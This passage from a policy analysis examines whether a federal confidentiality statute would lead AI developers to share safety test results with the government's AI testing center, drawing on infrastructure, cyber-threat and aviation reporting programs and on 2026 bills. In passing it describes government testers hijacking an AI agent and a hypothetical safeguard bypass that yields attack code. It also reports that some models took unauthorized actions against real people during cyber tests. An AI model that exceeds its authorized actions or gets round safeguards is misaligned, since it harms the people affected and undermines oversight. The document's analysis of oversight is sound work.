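If the old rules had been the main obstacle, submissions should then have risen sharply. It is hard to tell whether they did. DHS reported in *Updates to Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program* (2016) that it had received submissions from all 16 infrastructure sectors. But it admitted that it had no automated way to collect statistics on submissions, which may explain why later totals are hard to find.

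Even a large total of PCII submissions would be hard to interpret, because DHS made PCII protection part of its own security surveys and site visits, as *Using & Disseminating PCII* explains. A chemical plant manager might accept PCII's terms mainly to get a free government security assessment. The protection may have made the manager more willing to let the assessors in, but counting submissions can't separate the two motives.

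The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Policy* (2021) concluded that the availability of information-sharing programs had not necessarily led companies to use them. It quotes the railroads' trade association, which told DHS in 2016 that its industry lacked confidence in how officials would protect Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) and expected breaches to go "effectively unpunished". It adds that companies worried about their reputations and share prices even when the government promised confidentiality.

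After the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the company did not immediately give CISA technical details that might have helped protect other targets, although PCII protection was available. Congress passed CIRCIA the next year to make reporting compulsory, which suggests that it no longer expected confidentiality to be enough on its own. We can't yet tell whether CIRCIA's protections make reports more frank, because the duty to report has not taken effect.

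### The automated threat-sharing program

Better data are available for the 2015 Information Sharing Act. Under the act, CISA runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes technical details of attacks between organizations' computers. The act's protections were in force continuously from the service's launch in 2016 until September 2025. During that time, use of the service rose, collapsed and partly recovered, according to figures in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

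| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general's 2024 audit attributed much of the drop in volume to one federal agency, which stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about moving its data into the system, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The inspector general also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. CISA had stopped promoting the service in May 2022, and the auditors never found out why. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported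 that the number of indicators in the collection for federal agencies fell by almost 96% between 2021 and 2022.

The pause in promotion can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the participants outside the federal government had already left by the end of 2021. The inspector general later asked 135 participants for their views of the service, and only 10 replied.

The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single contributor, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

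The legal protections stayed the same throughout, so they explain neither the collapse nor the recovery. The figures show that legal protection is not enough to attract organizations that have never heard of a program or to keep those that find it inconvenient, but they don't show how many would have joined without that protection. The number of participants is also a rough measure, because it includes organizations that only receive data.

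### The 2025 lapse

The lapse of the 2015 act in October 2025 came closer to an experiment, because it removed the protections for newly shared information while the sharing systems kept running. CISA officials had told the inspector general that the volume of shared indicators would probably fall if the act expired. The law firm Goodwin also warned that the lapse could discourage sharing (*CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain*, 2025).

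Later that month, Nick Andersen, who led CISA's cybersecurity division, told reporters that sharing was "holding steady". He credited CISA's reputation and its long-term collaboration tools, according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025).

This is weak evidence against the more alarming predictions. Andersen was speaking for an agency with a strong reason to reassure its partners. The lapse lasted only six weeks, and many companies probably expected Congress to renew the law. Automated feeds also keep running until someone turns them off. On the other hand, the government shutdown had sent many of CISA's staff home, which could have reduced sharing regardless of the law. There seem to be no published measurements that separate these effects.

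The threat-sharing figures also suggest that the effect of a lapse is hard to measure when one company supplies most of the indicators, because the total then depends largely on what that company's lawyers decide.

Industry still says the protections matter, and in November 2026, 35 industry groups urged Congress to extend them (DiMolfetta 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Their concern may well be sincere, but a company would want protection from lawsuits even if it would share the same information without it.

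### Aviation safety reporting

The best evidence for legal protection comes from outside cybersecurity. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

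The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program for pilots to report their mistakes in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report, and they send the pilot a receipt.

An FAA regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the agency from using these reports "or information derived therefrom" in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The regulation expressly covers derivative use, but it is unclear whether PCII and CIRCIA do.

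The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar. Even then, it normally waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years.

Pilots, controllers and others have sent more than two million reports to NASA's aviation safety reporting program. The program works, but confidentiality is only one of the reasons. A pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace has a personal reason to report it, because the receipt may save the pilot's license. NASA also has no power to punish anyone, and one pilot among hundreds of thousands can easily stay anonymous. A developer that reported a safeguard failure to CAISI would have none of these advantages, and CAISI belongs to the same department as the export control bureau.

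A later FAA program shows that recorded errors can rise sharply for reasons other than better reporting. In 2008 the agency began letting air traffic controllers report their own errors without punishment. Recorded errors rose by 53% between the 2009 and 2010 fiscal years, and the FAA gave much of the credit to better reporting. But the Transportation Department's inspector general pointed out that errors had also risen by 39% at centers where computers had long detected them. Much of the overall increase was therefore probably a real rise in errors.

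The same problem would arise with AI. If developers reported twice as many safeguard failures after Congress passed a statute, they might have become more candid, or their models might have become harder to control. CAISI's own tests could help distinguish these explanations, much as the computers did for the FAA. CAISI could record what each developer disclosed before testing, compare it with what the testers then found, and see whether the gap shrank after the law changed.

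### What developers share without a statute

Five developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models, although no law was written to protect the results. This is strong evidence that they don't need a statute to provide access. It is less useful for judging whether they would also volunteer written reports of known weaknesses.

But at least one developer has gone further. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute unprotected versions of its models, details of how its safeguards were built, and documentation of vulnerabilities it already knew about. The last item is very close to the safeguard report in the example, so a new statute is not always needed for a company to share such a report.

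Anthropic wrote that account before the enforcement actions of 2026. A company that shared its known weaknesses freely in 2025 might now ask its lawyers first. If so, it would be worried about what the government might do with the information, not about a FOIA request.

It is harder to tell what developers still withhold. Anthropic's account did not mention giving testers its model weights or telling them how it protects those weights. A developer might well withhold information this sensitive, but the testers may also never have asked for it, since they don't need to know where the company keeps its servers to look for ways around a model's refusals.

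When developers hesitated in public, they had concerns besides confidentiality. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that leading AI companies wanted the British institute to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take, and what would happen if it found a risk. Infrastructure owners had raised much the same concerns about PCII with GAO in 2006.

### What developers have asked for

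In early 2025, the White House invited comments on its plan for AI policy, and several developers used them to describe the relationship they wanted with the government. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with federal testers. In return, participating companies would get a much larger benefit than confidentiality: protection from liability, including relief from state laws on the security of frontier models.

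Google came closer to asking for secrecy. It urged the government to oppose rules, including those in other countries, that would force companies to disclose trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards. It was mainly objecting to regulation, but the same worry would apply to a safeguard report that leaked from CAISI.

Anthropic wanted the government to get better at testing models for national security risks. It also asked for classified and unclassified channels through which developers and intelligence agencies could exchange information about threats. The government would get more information, and developers would get useful information in return.

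None of the three companies made a secrecy law for test data its central request. They may have thought that existing law was good enough, or that Congress was unlikely to pass a new one. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on mandatory reporting might have produced a clearer answer, because the department would have had to respond to companies' main concerns in a final rule, but it never issued one.

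Policy submissions are also a poor guide to what a company would insist on. OpenAI kept working with CAISI without getting relief from state laws, and Google DeepMind later signed an agreement too.

### Other reasons to cooperate

Useful feedback is probably the most important of the other motives for sharing information. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought other defenses made the flaws useless to an attacker, but CAISI's testers combined the flaws with another technique and took control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons that a company could not easily get elsewhere. The PCII program did not offer its early submitters comparable help.

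A developer that wants to sell to federal agencies also has good reason to stay on friendly terms with government testers, even before testing becomes a formal condition of a contract. Testing can also help a company's reputation, because the company can tell customers and investors that the government has examined its model.

Some companies may cooperate because they fear being forced to. A company that expects a mandate can reasonably hope that volunteering will delay or soften it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first agreements seven months after the Commerce Department's mandatory survey, and OpenAI promised early access soon after the June 2026 order. The timing doesn't prove that either company acted out of fear, and both had publicly supported government testing.

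These motives better explain why a developer would let CAISI test its model than why it would volunteer bad news. A company competing for a contract wants the government to see a successful test, and one trying to avoid regulation has little reason to describe its failures in detail. Only a developer that wants feedback clearly gains from being candid, because testers who know about an unfinished repair can concentrate on it.

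A statute would therefore be most likely to change what a developer writes down, especially if the statute limited how officials could use the information. In the example, the developer would probably send CAISI its model with or without a new law. But the law might affect whether the developer also sent the report on the safeguard failure and admitted in it the repair was only half done.

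## The cost to public oversight

If a new law led the developer to admit that its repair was only half done, the law would also hide that admission from the hospitals that buy the model and the state officials who regulate it. Congress accepted a similar tradeoff when it created PCII, despite objections from critics who predicted that companies would exploit the program.

### The 2002 dispute over PCII

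In late July 2002, the House passed a homeland security bill with broad secrecy provisions, and a Senate committee approved a narrower version, S. 2452. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's comparison of the two bills.

| Issue | S. 2452 | House text, which became law |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Records about threats to infrastructure and its vulnerabilities | A broadly defined class of information, plus the submitter's identity |
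| Information a company files to win a federal benefit | Not protected | Protected unless an exclusion applies, such as the one for licensing |
| State records laws | Still apply to copies the state obtained independently | Do not apply to information the state receives under the program |
| Civil lawsuits | No limit on use | No direct use without the submitter's consent |
| Criminal penalty for leaks | None | Up to a year in prison |

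The Senate bill would also have required the head of Congress's audit agency to report on how companies and agencies used the protections, including how many access requests the agencies denied.

The House rejected a floor amendment to remove the secrecy provisions. The Senate bill never reached a floor vote. After the November election, the Senate adopted the House's provisions on infrastructure information unchanged. Senators revived the narrower text in January 2003, but it did not become law.

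Critics feared that a company could hide almost any embarrassing fact by labeling it infrastructure information and sending it to the government. Their main example was chemical plants. Other federal laws require these plants to report which dangerous substances they hold and release, so that neighbors can find out. Because the new protections applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law", critics worried that a plant could use them to keep the same facts from the public. Industry representatives replied that they did not intend to evade existing laws and wanted to protect only information about threats and vulnerabilities.

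There appears to be no known case of a company using PCII this way. The closest is Santa Clara County's attempt to withhold its map, but the county is a local government, and it lost in court. The law also made the critics' example less likely than they feared, because sending facts to the Department of Homeland Security doesn't excuse a plant from reporting them elsewhere.

But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has abused the program. It received few submissions in its early years, and abuse would be hard to detect from outside because the law keeps even the submitter's name secret. The Senate bill, which was not enacted, would have provided for an audit that might have found abuse.

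Officials have also made information secret when no company had asked them to. Telephone companies' reports of major outages were public until 2004, when the Federal Communications Commission made them confidential after the Department of Homeland Security warned that they could help terrorists.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

In a similar case, The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9, 2026, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, identifies Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. It links the decision to concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The instruction does not appear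 to be public.

NIST lists several publications by the center from after June, but none assesses an American model. They include assessments of three Chinese models, guidance on handling incidents during training, and a draft on measuring how much a model helps its users. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, therefore overstates the change when it says the center had "stopped publishing its research" by November.

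Even before June, the public got few such assessments. According to UK AISI, the British institute, it and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Since then, CAISI seems to have reported on American models mainly to compare them with Chinese ones, apart from an account of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

Even these comparisons can be vague. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from July 8, matched the Chinese model's abilities to those of named American models that were several months old. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a simulated attack on a company network in which Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps. "The most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5, but the text does not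 name them.

The center also reportedly dropped its findings on whether Chinese models spread propaganda or censor their answers. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Secretary about this in August. He pointed out that under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to publish such findings "as appropriate". Such findings would not help a hacker, so the security argument does not explain their absence. But Khanna was relying on press reports, and nobody has shown that the June instruction led the center to drop the findings.

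### What the public loses

Critics of secrecy argue that customers, states and researchers are losing the only independent findings about these models. The AP story compares AI with cars. Federal testers crash cars into walls and publish the results, so a family can compare two cars before buying one. A hospital choosing between two AI models relies much more on what their developers say. A state attorney general who suspects that a developer's safety claims are false could also check them against federal test results.

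Budd (2026), a Republican senator, argued to the White House in June that researchers benefit when they can build on the government's methods and results. He added that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He accepted the need to protect national security but asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

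The British institute also produces independent findings, however. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. In August the institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cyber tests (MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026)). American customers can learn quite a lot from a foreign government, but it is not accountable to them and can't tell them what their own officials knew.

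That gap matters most when officials and a developer disagree. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that government testers may think a flaw is more serious than the developer does, and that under a voluntary system the developer can apparently release the model anyway. If CAISI considered the half-finished repair too weak and the developer released the model on schedule, customers would not know that CAISI had objected.

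Secrecy could equally hide officials who were too lenient. Some critics told the AP that the center's findings could be altered or muted to please the industry. In October two Democratic senators asked the administration how much influence companies had over its unpublished testing framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Protect Democracy's lawsuit also concerns the framework. Without the framework's text or the test results, outsiders can't tell whether these suspicions are fair.

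The Pentagon has also stopped publishing reports on its weapons tests. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) cites a watchdog group's analysis of how the testing office's reports used to work. Congress put that office in charge of live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armored vehicle. The Bradley example supports independent testing more than publication, since lawmakers could have received honest results in private.

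### The security and commercial replies

The security case for secrecy is strongest for details an attacker could use directly, such as test logs and the safeguard report. Even a score alone can help an attacker decide which model is worth breaking into, and it shows foreign governments how far ahead American developers are.

But officials have published the same kind of finding about a Chinese model. The Kimi K3 assessment reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. It came out four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for making the weights public. Officials could defend the difference in treatment because attackers would soon be able to test Kimi K3 themselves, whereas an American developer that controls its model can fix a flaw before the public hears of it. That is a good reason to delay a report on an American model, but not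 to withhold it forever.

Developers also object on commercial grounds. While testing is voluntary, published criticism hurts only the companies that take part. It can also mislead readers, because a headline might not mention that the testers turned off a model's safeguards, as they did with the American models in the Kimi K3 comparison.

The British experience suggests that developers can tolerate some publicity. They have kept giving the British institute access even though it publishes findings, and they publish some of those findings themselves. OpenAI called for CAISI to be strengthened a week before the news of the halt. None of this shows that developers would accept a damaging report about an unreleased model, published over their objections.

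### Publishing the government's conclusions

One way to reduce the conflict is to protect what a company submits while requiring the government to publish its own conclusions. Exemption 4 already makes this distinction roughly, because it covers only information that comes from outside the government. A statute could make the distinction clearer and require publication instead of leaving requesters to seek it in court. The table applies this approach to the safeguard report.

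| Fact | How CAISI knows it | Would CAISI publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can be made to write working attack code | Its own tests | Yes, when the model is released |
| How often the method succeeds | Its own tests | Yes, once a repair works |
| The phrasing that gets around the refusals | The developer's report, confirmed by tests | No |
| The repair is only half done | The developer's report | Only if CAISI's tests also show it |
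| The two early customers' names | The developer's report | No |

The third row shows that the source of a fact can't be the only test of whether to publish it. CAISI would have used the phrasing in its own experiments, so a rule requiring the government to publish everything it generated would make the attack public. The statute would need a separate exception for details that would help someone carry out an attack.

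In the fourth row, publication could discourage candor. CAISI might never have tested the repair if the developer had not admitted that it was unfinished. If the admission leads to a published finding, the next developer may keep quiet. CAISI could reduce this risk by giving the developer time to finish the repair and by stating in the published report that the developer had itself disclosed the flaw. A rule against publishing any conclusion prompted by a submission would protect candor better, but it would let a developer keep a flaw out of public reports by being the first to mention it.

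PCII's marking rule comes close to that result, since it covers any government analysis that refers to a submission, even implicitly. An AI statute would have to leave out that rule for CAISI's conclusions to be public.

### Delayed and aggregated reports

Delaying publication would address the danger of describing a flaw that hasn't been fixed. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. If CAISI followed that practice and received the safeguard report a month before launch, customers would use the model for about two months before learning of the problem. Waiting only for the repair would be worse, because a developer could delay publication indefinitely by never finishing it. CAISI could publish a short warning at launch and a fuller account after the repair or a fixed period, whichever came first. It could still withhold a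 method that worked on other models.

Aggregated reports combine results from several companies so that readers can't easily connect a finding to one of them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* did this with two years of the institute's tests. The approach suits legislators and researchers who want to know whether safeguards are generally improving. In the example, CAISI might report that testers had bypassed the safeguards of four of the five models they examined that year. The developer would remain anonymous, but the hospital choosing a model would have to worry about all five because it wouldn't know which four had failed.

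A third approach varies access according to the danger. In the 1990s, Congress required chemical plants to prepare plans describing what a worst-case accident would do to the surrounding area. The Environmental Protection Agency was about to put the plans online when security officials objected. The agency agreed to withhold the worst-case analyses, but public interest groups said they would obtain them under FOIA and post them. In 1999, Congress exempted the analyses from FOIA.

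According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency's 2000 rule put the least sensitive parts online and paper copies of the rest in federal reading rooms, about one per state. Visitors could look up information on up to 10 plants a month, plus any that might affect their own area. This let residents check a nearby plant without letting anyone easily compile a national list of targets.

Reading rooms would not work for the safeguard report, because the method is short enough for a visitor to memorize. They would suit longer material, such as test procedures or CAISI's reasoning about whether a repair was good enough. Customers and researchers could evaluate that material without learning how to attack the model.

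### Congress, auditors and whistleblowers

Some information that can't safely be made public could still go to people who oversee the government on the public's behalf. PCII rules let officials share information with Congress and its auditors but don't require it, and members of Congress often can't force an agency to answer their letters unless a committee's majority supports them. A statute could instead require CAISI to give the relevant committees, including their minority members, any finding that a developer had released a model without fixing a serious flaw.

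In the example, the committees could ask CAISI why it had not warned customers. They could not safely publish the report, but auditors could publish how many times developers had released models in that condition. The audit in S. 2452 would be a useful starting point, though it would have counted submissions and refusals without checking whether anyone had fixed the problems.

Whistleblower rules are needed when the official account is wrong. Critics in 2002 thought PCII's criminal penalty would discourage government employees from exposing misconduct. Federal law protects an employee who reveals a serious danger to public safety, even to a journalist, unless another law specifically prohibits the disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security on flights. Government regulations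 prohibited the disclosure, but the Court held that only a prohibition in a statute counts.

A new confidentiality statute could prohibit disclosures that whistleblower law now protects. A CAISI tester who saw a manager delete a finding about a half-finished repair could still go to the inspector general, but might lose protection for telling a reporter about the deletion. Congress could continue to protect employees who reveal misconduct while still punishing anyone who publishes an attack method.

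### State laws that combine publication with confidentiality

California already requires both publication and secrecy. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sorts information by document:

- **Safety frameworks.** Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, under section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code.
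- **Release reports.** When they deploy a new model, section 22757.12(c) requires them to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and to say how far outside evaluators took part.
- **Redactions.** Section 22757.12(f) lets developers remove what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.
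- **Confidential reports.** Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Section 22757.13(f) exempts both from the state's public-records law.
- **Public totals.** From 2027, section 22757.13(g) requires the office to publish an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents.

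The law also protects employees who work on these risks. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, a developer may not stop them from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, in article 44-B of the General Business Law, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach. Developers publish frameworks, which they can redact, and some of their reports to the state are confidential. The act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

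These laws would give the public limited information about the safeguard failure. Nobody has exploited it, so it is not a critical safety incident under California law. It may not count as a catastrophic risk either, because SB 53 limits that term to harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, that are caused in one of the ways it lists. The list covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but a criminal who asks for attack code and then uses it is overseeing the attack. The developer might therefore be free to leave the failure out of its release report, and SB 53 might not protect an engineer who reported it.

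A failure that helped users make a biological weapon would fit the definition much better. The developer would have to publish a summary of its assessment when it released the model, but it could redact the method. Readers would at least know that the developer had removed something and roughly why, whereas PCII gives the public no comparable notice.

SB 53 also shows why a federal statute should deny protection to facts that another law requires a company to publish. If California required a company to publish the summary, CAISI would have no good reason to keep it secret, although it could still protect the full report. This rule would answer the critics of 2002, because chemical plants would have gained nothing by sending Homeland Security information they already had to disclose.

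Depending on its wording, the federal law could reduce what developers publish under California's SB 53. If Congress copied section 705's ban on disclosure by any person, instead of PCII's limits on what officials may release, a developer could argue that federal law barred it from publishing its own test results. It could then cite SB 53's exception for complying with other laws to redact them.

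## What a confidentiality statute for AI test data would need to say

In 2026, members of Congress wrote at least three proposals to keep some information about AI risks confidential. Only one would protect what developers give CAISI for testing, and none appears to have become law. But each contains useful wording, and their gaps show what a complete statute would have to add.

### The Great American AI Act draft

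The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released it on June 4 to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

Section 102 would establish CAISI by statute and protect the information that developers and outside evaluators share with it for its work. The information would be exempt from FOIA under section 552(b)(3), and nobody could make it public without the consent of whoever shared it. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it "to regulate an activity of such entity".

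This would protect the safeguard report better than existing law does, whether or not the developer volunteered it. The ban on regulation also omits CIRCIA's word "solely", which would make it harder for a regulator that had the same facts from another source to get around the ban. The draft does not address evidence that a regulator subpoenas after hearing about the report.

The clause has other gaps. It covers only what others provide to CAISI, so it leaves out CAISI's own measurements and anything a developer gives directly to the NSA or CISA under the June executive order. It has no rule for lawsuits, no penalty for leaks and no exception for emergencies. It protects whoever supplied the information, who may not be the developer. If an outside evaluator sent CAISI a report on a developer's model, the evaluator could consent to publication, and a regulator could use the report against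 the developer.

A more serious problem is that the confidentiality clause expires with the rest of Section 102, three years after enactment. The draft has no savings clause for information that developers have already shared, so a safeguard report submitted in the first year could lose its protection in the fourth.

Section 111 would require developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to CAISI within 15 days. The definition includes "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which covers the safeguard failure in the example even though nobody has exploited it. Within CAISI, only staff who needed to know could read the incident report, but any state attorney general could opt in to receive a copy and could sue over violations of the section.

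Section 111 has no FOIA exemption of its own. The exemption in section 102 may not cover incident reports, because it applies to information shared under CAISI's listed duties, and the list doesn't mention receiving such reports. The developer's account of the flaw could therefore have strong protection as part of a test but much weaker protection as an incident report.

Section 112 would make large developers hire licensed private auditors, who would report to CAISI twice a year. The section exempts the audit reports from FOIA but does not cite paragraph (b)(3), so on its own the exemption would fail the 2009 citation rule. Section 102 might fix this, because receiving audit results is one of CAISI's listed duties. But section 102 also directs CAISI to refer problems in the audits to the Attorney General and regulators, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on using submissions to regulate.

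Finally, section 301 would extend the 2015 Information Sharing Act from 2026 to 2035 and add vulnerabilities in AI to its definition of a cyber threat indicator. This would help a developer argue that the act covers its safeguard report. However, the draft does not change the definition of a "security control", so a court could still decide that a model's refusal to write attack code is not one.

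### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a bill developed from the draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident more narrowly than the draft did. The term covers theft of or tampering with model weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test. Developers would no longer have to report a flaw that nobody had exploited, so whether they disclosed it would again depend on how well the law protected the report.

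The bill would also have the Commerce Department write rules for submitting audit reports securely and protecting trade secrets in them. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. By then 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

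### Senator Warner's bill

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to hand over much more. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to comply after a seven-day warning would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day.

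The bill attaches no confidentiality clause to this access. The omission matters less for FOIA, because a 1959 law already lets the NSA withhold information about its activities, and weights are probably trade secrets. But the bill would not stop the NSA from passing its test results to a regulator. It would also open the NSA's test facility to infrastructure operators, their software suppliers, researchers and other federal agencies before the model's release. The NSA would set terms of use, but the bill requires only that those terms limit what researchers publish.

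Warner put stronger protections elsewhere in the bill. Companies could voluntarily report AI incidents to NIST, and companies that supply AI to the government could exchange threat information with the NSA. The bill would exempt what they shared from FOIA and state records laws, and sharing it would not waive any legal privilege. The developer might get this protection by sending its safeguard report to NIST, if finding a flaw counts as an "event" that materially increases the risk of harm. NIST could then put an anonymous description of the flaw in a public database. These provisions would not keep regulators from using the report.

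### Representative Latta's amendment

The tightest wording is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a proposal with a much narrower purpose that Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered in June. It would let AI companies jointly delay a dangerous release without violating antitrust law, as long as they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

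Officials could use a notice "solely" to decide whether to seek an injunction against companies that were acting in bad faith or harming competition. They would have to withhold it "without discretion" under section 552(b)(3). These rules would also cover information derived from a notice, such as a summary, if it would reveal the notice's substance.

The amendment combines a use restriction with a properly drafted FOIA exemption in a few lines. It covers only these antitrust notices, so it would not protect test data, but Congress could adapt it by changing the permitted purpose.

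### What information to cover

Of the three existing regimes, PCII has the most useful definition, because it covers security tests, vulnerability assessments and repairs. To adapt it for AI, Congress would have to remove the requirement of a link to infrastructure, which excludes most findings about pathogens. Latta's amendment has a better list of dangers, including help with biological and cyber weapons, loss of control over a model, and theft of weights. Warner's bill adds a phrase that closely fits the safeguard report: "attacks designed to circumvent or degrade the safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms".

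A list of dangers would still leave out some test data, such as the names of early customers. It would be simpler to define the information by the reason it exists:

> Covered test information means information that a developer gives a federal agency for testing an AI model, and information that an agency produces by testing it.

If the statute covered material that CAISI produces, it would protect CAISI's measurements, test questions and scoring rules. It could also keep everything CAISI learns secret, so the statute would need a separate duty to publish CAISI's conclusions.

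A developer might send CAISI damaging documents that had little to do with the test, just to protect them. CAISI should therefore be able to return unrelated documents, as the PCII program can when a submission doesn't qualify. The definition should also exclude any fact that another law requires the developer to publish.

### Voluntary, contractual and required submissions

CIRCIA is the best model here because it protects both required and volunteered reports. But it covers only reports to CISA, and test data may go to CAISI, the NSA or an agency that is buying the model. An AI statute should protect the data at any federal agency and in any copy an agency makes. It should also make every answer confidential without a label, as in Commerce's section 705 surveys, so that an engineer's answer on a video call would have the same protection as a formal report.

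Whether a submission is required or voluntary could still affect what regulators may do with it. A developer that must submit its test results does not need an incentive to do so. But it may volunteer that a repair is only half done because the law limits how regulators can use that information. Congress could keep all the data from the public but limit regulators' use of only what developers disclose beyond their legal duties.

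If testing is a condition of a contract, the agency buying the model needs to use the results to decide whether to buy it and to check whether the developer has kept its promises. The statute should permit those uses and restrict use by other agencies.

### FOIA and state records laws

CIRCIA cites the right paragraph of FOIA, and the 2015 act and Latta's amendment add that agencies have no discretion. An AI statute could combine them:

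> Covered test information is exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5. Agencies shall withhold it without discretion, except as this section provides.

The exceptions would need specific criteria. If officials could release test data whenever they thought it would serve the national interest, a court might reject the exemption, as the D.C. Circuit did with the export law in *Kreps*.

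For state records, PCII's wording suits AI better than CIRCIA's broader exemption, because a public university could not use PCII's wording to hide its own research on AI safeguards. The change needed for AI is to cover public bodies that receive test data as trusted partners, such as a city-owned power company, even if the developer sends them the data directly.

### Limits on regulators

CIRCIA has the clearest ban on using a report to regulate the company that submitted it, and it sensibly lets agencies use reports to write general rules. The ban in the Great American draft is dangerous because it has no exceptions. If a developer told CAISI that its model could help someone make a pathogen, no agency could use that information to order a repair.

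A complete ban would make even less sense if Congress let the government block releases, because the officials deciding whether to block a model would have to be free to use its test results. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have this power.

A better rule would bar agencies from basing a fine, an order or a debarment on a developer's admission of a flaw, provided the developer made it before testers found the flaw. Agencies could still penalize developers for flaws that testers found first. Developers would then gain from disclosing flaws early, much as pilots gain from reporting a mistake to NASA within 10 days. The protection would have to continue after testers confirmed the developer's account, because otherwise a single experiment could cancel it.

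CAISI would need to record what the developer had disclosed before each test began, because the two sides might later disagree about who knew first. It should also remain free to ask the developer to fix problems before release, which is a large part of the reason for testing.

### Derivative use

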